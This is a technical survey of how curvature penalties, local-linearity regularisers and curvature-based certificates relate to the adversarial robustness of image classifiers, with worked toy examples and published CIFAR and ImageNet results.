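A penalty on the first derivative flattens the loss at a training input, but an attacker moves away from that input. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 there. If the slope stays at 1, the attacker must move a distance of 1 to raise the loss by 1. If the slope grows by 100 per unit of distance, moving 0.13 is enough. A small slope therefore gives little protection unless it also changes slowly nearby.

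Adversarial training seems to reduce the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single gradient-sign step and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, these figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one step finds almost the worst perturbation, so further steps add little.

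Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that the fall in curvature is a cause of the robustness and doesn't merely accompany it. They support this with a bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, and with networks they trained to have low curvature without using adversarial examples.

### How curvature shortens the distance to an error

Let g be the loss gradient at an input, H the input Hessian, and c the loss gap, which is how far the loss must rise before the label changes. With two classes, the label changes when the probability of the true class falls to a half, so c is log 2 minus the current loss. The bounds rest on a quadratic assumption, namely that a perturbation r changes the loss by

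g·r + ½rᵀHr

Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which the theorem assumes is not negative, and let u be the unit vector along which the loss has that curvature. The L2 length of the smallest fooling perturbation r* then satisfies

(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the left-hand side. The upper bound comes from one particular attack, which moves straight along u.

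For a loss gap of 1, the lower bound takes these values:

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The last column gives √(2c/ν), the limit of the bound as the gradient goes to zero. At a curvature of 0.1, removing the gradient makes the bound almost five times larger. At a curvature of 100, doing so raises the bound only from 0.13 to 0.14. A gradient penalty can therefore raise the bound very little for a network whose loss is strongly curved.

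The two bounds coincide when g points along u. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine between g and u of 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random directions in an image of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02. If the gradient norm, loss gap and curvature are all 1, the smallest perturbation is between 0.73 and 0.78 for a cosine of 0.90, and between 0.73 and 1.05 for a cosine of 0.43.

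These bounds are for the quadratic approximation, and the network itself may be easier to fool. In the small two-class model from the first section, g is parallel to u at x, so both bounds equal 0.205. That is close to 0.2, the distance to the boundary if the ReLU never switched on. But the ReLU does switch on, and the true distance is 0.148, which is below the lower bound because the Hessian at x contains no information about a unit that is off there.

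### Computing Hessian-vector products

A Hessian-vector product Hz is the rate at which the loss gradient changes as the input moves along z. The simplest way to compute it is a finite difference:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

where ∇ℓ is the loss gradient and h is a small step.

Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to avoid the approximation. The method differentiates each equation in the ordinary gradient computation with respect to the distance moved along z. Pearlmutter wrote it for derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same rules apply to the inputs. For the small model at x and the direction z = (1, 0), the computation goes as follows.

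1. The logits change at the rates 2 and −1, which are the entries in the first column of the Jacobian.
2. The probability of class 1 changes at the rate 0.73 × 0.27 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.59, and the probability of class 2 changes at the rate −0.59.
3. The loss gradient is (p₁ − 1)·(2, 1) + p₂·(−1, −3), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities. It therefore changes at the rate 0.59·(2, 1) − 0.59·(−1, −3) = (1.77, 2.36).

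This is the exact product, and it takes about as much computation as another gradient. A finite difference with h = 0.01 gives (1.76, 2.34). Pearlmutter warns that the finite difference is numerically awkward. The step must be small for the approximation to hold, but a small step means subtracting two nearly identical vectors, which loses precision.

For ReLU networks, the drawback of an exact Hessian-vector product is that it captures only the curvature that the softmax and cross-entropy add to the loss. The logits are piecewise linear, so their gradients change only by jumping at the boundaries between linear regions, where the Hessian doesn't exist. These boundaries have zero volume, so the logits' Hessian is zero almost everywhere, however sharply the function bends overall.

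A finite step can cross a ReLU boundary, in which case the finite difference includes the jump in the gradient there. In the small model, a step of 0.2 along (1, 0) switches the ReLU on, and the finite difference becomes (106, −10) instead of (1.77, 2.36). This is useless as an estimate of the Hessian at x, but it is a much better measure than the exact value of how much the gradient changes over a distance that an attacker might cover. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prefer finite differences for this reason.

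### CURE

Their method, CURE (for "curvature regularization"), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The *Curvature Propagation Appendix* gives a short proof and recommends estimating the average with exact products Hz.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that only a few eigenvalues are large, which makes random directions inefficient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so if one eigenvalue dominates, a random unit vector captures on average 1/3,072 of its square, while a vector with a cosine of 0.43 to the corresponding eigenvector captures 18%. CURE therefore uses one direction for each training image, derived from the gradient.

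1. Compute the loss gradient, replace each entry with its sign, and divide by the length of the result to get a unit vector z.
2. Compute the loss gradient again at x + hz.
3. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖². The factor 1/h² goes into the penalty's weight.
4. Multiply by that weight, which is 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for the larger WideResNet-28-10, and add the result to the loss.
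5. Differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights and update them.

The sign of the gradient suits L-infinity attacks, though the gradient itself gave almost identical results. Training starts from an ordinarily trained network and lasts 20 epochs, with a learning rate that falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The step h rises from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stays there.

The units of h are worth checking before reimplementing CURE. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of length 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 inputs moves each one by only 0.027 of a brightness level. If h refers to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, each input moves by 6.9 levels, close to the attack limit of 8. The 0-to-1 scale is more likely, because it fits the stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood.

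Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and compared it with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues:

| Network and accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
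| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy at a limit of 12/255, against a published 33% for adversarial training. The paper calls such results comparable to adversarial training, which is generous given the 7.4-point gap on the ResNet-18. The gains are still large for networks that never trained on adversarial examples.

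The gains don't appear to come from gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack called SPSA left it at 44.5%. If the gradients had been useless, SPSA should have lowered accuracy further than PGD did. CURE's developers ran these checks themselves, and independent re-tests are covered later in the report.

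Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also present CURE as needing less computation, because its penalty takes two backward passes while a strong attack takes about ten. That count leaves out differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) timed an epoch of CURE at about 500 seconds, the same as adversarial training with three PGD steps and five times as long as ordinary training. How much computation CURE saves therefore depends on its needing only 20 epochs of fine-tuning and on how many steps the competing attack takes.

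A penalty that measures curvature in only one direction can also miss the curvature that matters. In the small model, both entries of the loss gradient at x are negative, so z points towards smaller x₁, away from where the ReLU switches on. CURE's penalty at x therefore doesn't depend on the coefficient 29 for any choice of h.

### The local linearity regulariser

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search for the place where the linear approximation is worst. For a perturbation δ, the error of that approximation is

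|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Their local linearity measure γ is the largest value of this error over all perturbations within the attack limit. For every such perturbation,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The proof is to add and subtract δ·∇ℓ(x) inside the left-hand side and apply the triangle inequality. It needs no quadratic assumption.

In the small model with an L-infinity limit of 0.14, the linear approximation's error is largest at (1.14, −0.64), where the model picks the wrong class. The predicted rise in loss there is 0.04, but the actual rise is 0.54, so γ is 0.50. γ does reflect the ReLU that is off at x.

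The local linearity regulariser, LLR, adds two terms to the loss, λγ and μ|δ·∇ℓ(x)|, where λ and μ are weights and δ is the perturbation that gives the largest error, γ. To find δ, training starts from a random point within the limit and takes a few gradient steps that increase the error. If this search misses the largest error, it underestimates γ and the bound may not hold. The slope term also covers only the δ that the search finds, and another perturbation may follow the gradient more closely.

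This inner search resembles the one in adversarial training but seems to need fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps gave networks with 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. In a similar network trained this way, γ was around 10, compared with a loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. LLR reached 44.5% with two steps, but only 1.6% with one.

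A possible explanation comes from the small model, where PGD on the loss finds the misclassified corner only if the random start has x₁ above 1.1, which is true of one start in seven. A search for the largest linearity error finds the corner from just over half of starts, because the error grows in both directions away from x, including the direction in which the loss initially falls.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet in 7 hours with two search steps, compared with 36 hours and 30 steps for adversarial training on the same 128 chips. With perturbations limited to 4/255, LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training, measured on 1,000 images. At 16/255, both had only about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's.

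Most of the fivefold speed-up comes from using 30 steps for the baseline. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later obtained strong ImageNet results from adversarial training with three steps. LLR would save much less time against such a baseline. On CIFAR-10, LLR itself needed 10 or 15 steps.

### What softplus contributed

LLR requires a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced every ReLU with a softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which follows the same shape with a rounded corner. They also retrained the competing methods with softplus. These are their results for a WideResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under an attack that targets every wrong class in turn with 20 random restarts:

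| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, as published | 80.76% | 37.57% |
| CURE, retrained with softplus | 84.31% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, as published | 87.25% | 44.54% |
| Adversarial training, retrained with softplus | 85.11% | 48.79% |
| LLR with softplus | 86.83% | 51.13% |

Softplus is probably not the only reason CURE gained almost eight points, because the retrained networks also used a different learning-rate schedule. Qin and colleagues say this schedule largely explains why their baselines match or beat the published results.

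They trained the deeper WideResNet-40-8 using two methods with both activations, which allows a cleaner comparison. Softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79%. It slightly lowered that of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, from 50.84% to 50.53%. LLR reached 52.81%, but they ran it only with softplus, so how much it depends on the smoother activation is unknown.

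### Separating curvature from slope

The curvature of a cross-entropy loss is not independent of its slope. Take two classes and linear logits, and let a perturbation δ change the margin by m. If the true class has probability p, the loss changes by (1 − p)m to first order, ignoring the sign, and the curvature term δᵀHδ is p(1 − p)m². Therefore

(δ·∇ℓ)² = ((1 − p)/p)·δᵀHδ

If the loss has no curvature along δ, it has no slope along δ either. Qin and colleagues prove a similar inequality for any number of classes and conclude that penalising γ alone should be enough. This was mostly true in their CIFAR-10 tests, where removing the slope term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38%, but on ImageNet the same change lowered it by 5.7 points.

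The connection complicates the claim that low curvature causes robustness. A curvature penalty also shrinks gradients, and so could be acting as a gradient penalty. In general, the input Hessian of the loss is

JᵀSJ + Σ eₖHₖ

where J is the logit Jacobian, S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, eₖ is the error in the probability of class k, and Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k. The first term depends only on slopes and confidence. Only the second contains the curvature of the network itself.

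Srinivas and colleagues tried to separate curvature from gradient size with normalised curvature, which is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the sum of the gradient's norm and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the loss doubles both norms and leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

In the small model, the Hessian's norm is 4.9 at x, where the probability p of class 1 is 0.73, and 0.025 at an input with the same Jacobian and a p of 0.999. The normalised curvature is 3.7 at the first input and 5.0 at the second, so confidence no longer dominates the measurement. But with two classes and linear logits, normalised curvature equals p times the length of the margin's gradient. It still grows when the logits grow, so it is not fully separate from slope.

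The ratio was also more stable between training and test images. Srinivas and colleagues report that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the average normalised curvature of an ordinary network differed by about 2.5%. A likely reason is that a network that has nearly memorised its training images is confident on them, so its loss gradients there are tiny. A low Hessian norm on the training set is therefore poor evidence of low curvature on new images.

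### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues reduce curvature through the architecture. They bound the network's normalised curvature by a sum over its layers. Each layer's term is its curvature multiplied by its width and by the largest slopes of the layers up to and including it. By limiting every layer's curvature and slope, they can therefore limit the network's normalised curvature at every input without computing a Hessian.

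They use three components for this. Spectral normalisation fixes the largest stretch of each convolution and fully connected layer at 1. A modified batch normalisation, the step that rescales each layer's signals during training, has a learnable cap γ on how much it can amplify. The activation is a centred softplus,

(1/β)·log((1 + e^(βx))/2)

which approaches a ReLU when β is large and the straight line x/2 when β is near zero. Its normalised curvature is at most β. Training learns a β for each activation layer and penalises a weighted sum of the β values and the logarithms of the caps. It doesn't penalise the bound itself, because the product of slopes grows exponentially with depth.

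They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and attacked them with PGD under L2 limits:

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 0.1 | Accuracy at L2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
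| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting the normalised curvature by almost three quarters added only about two points of robust accuracy when the gradient stayed large. The gradient penalty alone added 23 points at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Once the gradient was small, lowering the curvature added another 2.3 points at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The larger gain at 0.2 makes sense because the curvature term grows with the square of the perturbation's size.

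CURE's results weaken the case that its robustness comes from reducing curvature. Compared with the gradient penalty, CURE had the same average gradient norm, robust accuracy within a point at both limits, and higher normalised curvature. On this dataset, CURE may have worked mainly by shrinking gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for L2 robustness, but their theorem shows that low curvature and a small gradient are together sufficient, because they limit how much the loss can change. The theorem doesn't rule out a robust network with high curvature, such as one whose loss bends sharply downwards away from the data.

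Speed is the clearer advantage. An epoch took about 160 seconds with the low-curvature architecture alone and 350 with the gradient penalty added, compared with 500 for adversarial training. However, the combined method was slightly less robust than adversarial training at both attack limits in the table, which were small.

### Penalising the Hessian directly

To leave out the curvature that the softmax adds, one can penalise the Hessian of the margin. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, do this, and they also replace the quadratic assumption with a worst case. Let f be the margin of a two-class network, and let K be the largest norm of its Hessian anywhere within a distance R of the input. Any perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

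min(R, f / (‖∇f‖ + ½RK))

The two quantities in the brackets are equal when R = (‖∇f‖/K)·(√(1 + 2Kf/‖∇f‖²) − 1). This is the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but it uses the margin instead of the loss gap and the highest curvature nearby instead of the curvature at the point. Finding a valid K is the hard part, and the next section covers it along with certificates.

During training, Mustafa and colleagues assume that the Hessian's norm at the input is close to its maximum nearby. They estimate the norm by starting from a random unit vector v and taking ten gradient steps to increase ‖Hv‖, computing Hv exactly with Pearlmutter's method. They repeat this for the margin between the correct class and each wrong class, so a ten-class problem needs nine searches per image. They also add the norm of each margin's gradient to the penalty.

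The results are preliminary. The curvature penalty made networks more robust than the cross-Lipschitz gradient penalty did on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, though on MNIST only at large perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with the curvature penalty were less robust than adversarially trained networks over most of the tested range. The method also needs smooth activations, because the Hessian of a ReLU network's margin is zero at almost every input.

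### The curvature of the activation function

A network's curvature has to come from its activations, since every other part is linear or nearly so. For a network with one hidden layer and output w₂·σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation, the input Hessian of the output is

W₁ᵀ·diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂)·W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag places the result on the diagonal of a matrix. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use this formula to argue that a smaller second derivative σ″ should make a network more robust.

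The experiments support a narrower claim. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 33.2 points with ReLUs and 7.2 with the SiLU, a smooth activation with low curvature. But final robust accuracy on test images was almost the same, at 49.3% and 48.9%. The gap was smaller with the SiLU because that network fitted the training images less closely. On CIFAR-100, the SiLU network's final robust test accuracy was 5.5 points higher, but the ReLU network matched it with early stopping.

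Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that less curvature isn't always better. They built a family of activations with an adjustable maximum second derivative and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two architectures and three forms of adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their best activation (maximum second derivative 7) reached 54.79%, compared with 51.69% for the GeLU (0.8), 48.08% for the SiLU (0.5) and 51.37% for the ReLU, whose second derivative is unbounded at the corner.

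A three-point gain from changing one function is useful, but Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once. To explain the gain, they measured second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in networks with ordinary training, and found them smallest in the same range. These measurements are weak evidence about curvature with respect to the input.

The best range, 4 to 10, could also shift with the initial weights or the strength of weight decay. One of the activations is a softplus with sharpness α, which equals an ordinary softplus applied to α times the input and then divided by α. A network with ordinary softplus units can therefore reproduce the sharper activation exactly by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. The two networks compute the same function, with the same input Hessian, even though their activations have different second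 derivatives. Any effect on robustness must come from how training chooses the weights.

### Sudden failure in single-step adversarial training

Curvature can also make adversarial training fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, so it needs far less computation than PGD, but it reliably finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient points the same way throughout the attack limit. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At about epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell suddenly from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to classify the images that FGSM produces but becomes vulnerable to other perturbations within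 the same limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the attack limit. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment and PGD accuracy collapsed at the same moment. Before then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step had been nearly as effective as many.

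An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. This raised the limit at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy still fell to zero at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation. At 8/255, perturbations from a random start are on average as long as an ordinary FGSM step of about 7/255. Using that shorter step without randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step, all with early stopping. The linear approximation is more accurate for a shorter perturbation, but the network is also trained against a weaker attack.

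Their penalty, GradAlign, keeps the full step and adds a term that rewards high gradient alignment. The small model shows how this differs from CURE. Wherever the ReLU is off, the loss gradient is a multiple of (3, 4) with the same sign, so its cosine with the gradient at x is exactly 1, even though its length changes. At (1.14, −0.64), where the ReLU is on, the cosine is −0.47. GradAlign therefore doesn't penalise the curvature that the softmax adds. It penalises only changes of direction, which are the changes that mislead a gradient-sign step. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse at larger limits too and brought single-step training close to training with ten PGD steps. For comparison, at 16/255 the random start reached 22.24% even with early stopping, and ten-step training reached 30.65%.

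GradAlign needs double backpropagation because the cosine contains input gradients. A later penalty, ELLE, avoids this by using only loss values to check linearity. It takes two random points within the attack limit and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value a straight line would give. In the small model, the losses at (1, −0.5) and (1.2, −0.5) are 0.31 and 1.54, so a straight line gives 0.93 halfway. The actual loss there is 0.24, so the penalty is 0.47. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the error of the linear approximation and combines this with a scaled step size.

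Preventing catastrophic overfitting may not require enforcing linearity. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found, in experiments with a simple architecture, that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent it but isn't necessary. The shorter FGSM step is consistent with this, since it delays catastrophic overfitting without adding a linearity penalty to the loss.

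## What small derivatives do and do not guarantee

The penalties described so far make derivatives small at or near the training inputs. Someone who deploys the network needs to know whether a new input will keep the same predicted label under every perturbation up to a given size. A proof that it will, for one input and one radius, is called a certificate.

A small gradient at a training image describes the network only for vanishingly small perturbations of that image, so it is not a certificate of robustness. A small average gradient norm over the training set is even less informative about any one image. If 99 images have a gradient norm of 0.1 and one has a norm of 10, the average is only about 0.2. Srinivas and colleagues found that such averages also carry over poorly to new images, where gradients can be much larger. A certificate requires a bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood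 of the new input, because the derivatives may change anywhere between that input and its perturbed version.

Some recent theoretical results still hold only at training points. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study classifiers whose scores at each training input respond only to changes along that input's own direction. They prove that such classifiers can have the maximum possible local robustness, but they define local robustness using a linear model with the same scores and Jacobian as the classifier at the training input. For the small two-class model from the first section, this linear approximation changes its label at a distance of 0.2, but the model itself changes its label at 0.148.

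### A function that is flat at every data point

The gap between a small derivative and a certificate can be as wide as one likes. Take any training inputs with labels +1 and −1, and choose a length a so small that all the inputs are at least 6a apart. For a new input, let d be the distance to the nearest training input and y the label of that training input. Define the score as

y · h(d/a)

where h(t) is 1 up to t = 1, falls in a straight line to −1 at t = 2, rises to 0 at t = 3 and stays there. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1.

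This classifier labels every training input correctly, and its gradient, Hessian and all higher derivatives are exactly zero at each one. Yet its label flips at a distance of 1.5a from each training input. If a is 0.001, there is an error 0.0015 away from every training input, and the slope in between reaches 2,000. Rounding the corners of h would make the function smooth without moving the errors far, so smooth activations don't rule out such errors.

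Exact penalties on the gradient, Jacobian or Hessian are zero for this function. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty is also zero, because they set the step's direction to zero where the gradient vanishes. CURE also takes its direction from the gradient, so it has no direction to step in. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) can detect the change, because it compares the loss at other points within the attack limit.

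Training doesn't usually seem to produce anything this extreme, since the ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty held up well under AutoAttack. But its robustness depends on which functions gradient descent tends to find, and a small penalty value alone would not have guaranteed it.

### A certificate from the gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a certificate that uses the gradient over a whole neighbourhood. Let m be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of another class, and let L(R) be the largest gradient norm of this gap anywhere within a distance R of the input. No perturbation shorter than

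min(R, m / L(R))

can make the other class win. The proof follows the straight line from the input to the perturbed input. The gap's total change is the sum of its changes along the line, and each of these is at most L(R) times the distance covered. The limit R is there because L(R) may not hold any further out. Every R gives a valid certificate, so one can search for the best, then repeat the calculation for every other class and keep the smallest result. For perturbations measured in another norm, L(R) uses the dual norm, as in the penalties.

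In the small model, this certificate is 0.1, the same as the local guarantee in the first section. Over the whole plane, the gap's gradient has a length of at most 26.3, so the certificate is 1/26.3, or 0.038, instead of the earlier 0.025.

Hein and Andriushchenko measured how much the local constant helps in networks with one hidden layer. They bounded it using the fact that a softplus unit's slope always increases with the unit's input. Within a distance R, that input can change by at most R times the length of the unit's weight vector, which limits the slope. Certificates from the global constant were on average 0.69 times as large as the local ones for an unregularised MNIST network, and only 0.13 times as large for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout. For deeper networks, their local calculation quickly requires too much computation because it has to treat almost every path through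 the network separately.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty they derive from this theorem measures gradients only at the training points. They describe it as a proxy for the quantity in the theorem. A low penalty therefore doesn't certify anything by itself, and they calculate the certificates separately after training.

### A certificate from curvature

A bound on curvature is another way to control the gradient over a neighbourhood. Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient at the input has a norm of 0.5. Dividing one by the other gives a radius of 4, which is correct only if the gradient doesn't grow. If the curvature of the margin is at most K everywhere nearby, the gradient norm at a distance r is at most 0.5 + Kr. Adding this up along the way, the margin falls by at most

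0.5r + ½Kr²

The certified radius is the r at which this reaches 2. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues from the previous section gives the same radius with the best choice of R.

The gradient certificate can use the same information by setting L(R) = 0.5 + KR, but this assumes the gradient has its largest value along the whole path.

| Curvature bound K | Radius from the gradient certificate | Radius from the curvature certificate |
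|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

With a curvature of 10, the safe radius is about a seventh of the naive one.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, start instead from the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses the loss and its curvature at a single point, and simplify it for two-class ReLU networks. They say their result gives a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks without much need to worry about how accurate the quadratic approximation is. The guarantee fails even for a linear classifier, because cross-entropy rises faster than its quadratic approximation as the input moves towards the boundary. If the margin's gradient has length 5 and the correct class has a probability of 0.999, the boundary is 1.38 away, but their formula gives a lower bound of 7.25.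 A curvature bound gives a certificate only if it uses the margin, or another function with a valid curvature bound over the whole neighbourhood.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get more out of a curvature bound by searching for the closest point on the decision boundary. For a chosen number η, they minimise

½ · (distance from the input)² + η · (margin)

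over all points. On the boundary the margin is zero, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Finding the minimum is usually hard because the margin may bend downwards. But if its curvature is never below −K and η is at most 1/K, the squared distance bends upwards enough to make the whole expression convex, and standard methods can find its true minimum. They then choose the η that gives the highest minimum.

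If the resulting point lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example, so no method could certify a larger radius. With a curvature penalty in training, this happened for 44.17% of MNIST test images on a two-layer network and 19.53% on a four-layer one. Without the penalty, the figures were 2.24% and 0.01%.

### Finlay and Oberman's bounds for individual images

Finlay and Oberman base their bounds on a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. When this loss is negative, the network is right, and its margin (the gap to an error) is minus the loss. Their simpler bound, the L-bound, divides this margin by L, the largest gradient norm of the loss over all inputs.

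Their other bound, the ω-bound, uses the gradient at the image. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, for any image and any perturbation up to size ε. The image is safe up to ε if

(gap − ω(ε)) / (gradient norm at the image) ≥ ε

This condition doesn't require a second derivative, so it also applies to ReLU networks. If the curvature is at most K, ω(ε) is at most ½Kε², and the condition gives the same radii as the curvature certificate above.

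The inequalities are proved, and the loss and gradient at an image take one evaluation each, but L and ω(ε) are estimates. Finlay and Oberman take the largest values from batches of data, then fit an extreme value distribution to predict how large the maximum could be. They say that this makes the results heuristic. Samples may miss a steep region if it is narrow enough, as in the function that flips beside every data point.

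Their own attacks caused more errors than the ω-bound's estimated maximum. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255, the estimated maximum error for a network with a weak gradient penalty was 19.40%, but attacks caused errors on 24.92% of images. With a stronger penalty and perturbations of up to 8/255, the estimated maximum was 55.30% and attacks reached 58.69%. An adversarially trained network also exceeded its estimated maximum, by less than a percentage point. The L-bound was too loose to certify any images in these L-infinity tests.

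The ω-bound is still useful for comparing networks. On ImageNet with L2 perturbations, it put the average distance to an error at 0.5 for the network trained without a penalty and 1.23 for the one trained with the stronger penalty. The attacks found errors at average distances of 0.55 and 1.75. The estimates therefore ranked the two networks correctly, but they couldn't guarantee any individual prediction.

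### Why valid bounds are loose

Researchers usually derive a valid bound for a deep network from bounds on its layers. For the Lipschitz constant, they multiply the layers' bounds, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. The product is usually too high because it assumes that every layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most.

Curvature bounds are looser still. If an outer function g follows an inner function h, the chain rule gives

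curvature of the whole ≤ (curvature of g) · (Lipschitz constant of h)² + (Lipschitz constant of g) · (curvature of h)

The square appears because the second derivative of the composition contains the first derivative of h twice. Suppose every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature of 1. The curvature bound is then 1 for one layer, 6 for two, 28 for three and 120 for four. With four layers, a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 0.5, the certified radius falls to 0.18. If every layer had a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead, the four-layer curvature bound would be only 4 and the radius would be 0.88.

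Singla and Feizi's curvature bound for deep networks contains the same squared products. Its effect is visible in the share of MNIST images that they could certify at an L2 radius of 0.5, using networks with sigmoid units, which have smooth S-shaped activations:

| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
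| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

Clean accuracy was above 97% in every case. The zeros don't mean the ordinary networks were fragile. On the four-layer network, CROWN, a competing method that bounds slopes instead of curvature, certified an average radius of 0.195, while the curvature certificate averaged 0.0045.

Penalising the curvature bound itself raised that network's curvature certificate to 1.05, more than 200 times its previous value, while CROWN's certificate only doubled, to 0.41. Much of the improvement in the curvature certificate therefore probably comes from a tighter bound rather than a more robust network. The tighter bound is still useful to someone who needs a proof of robustness.

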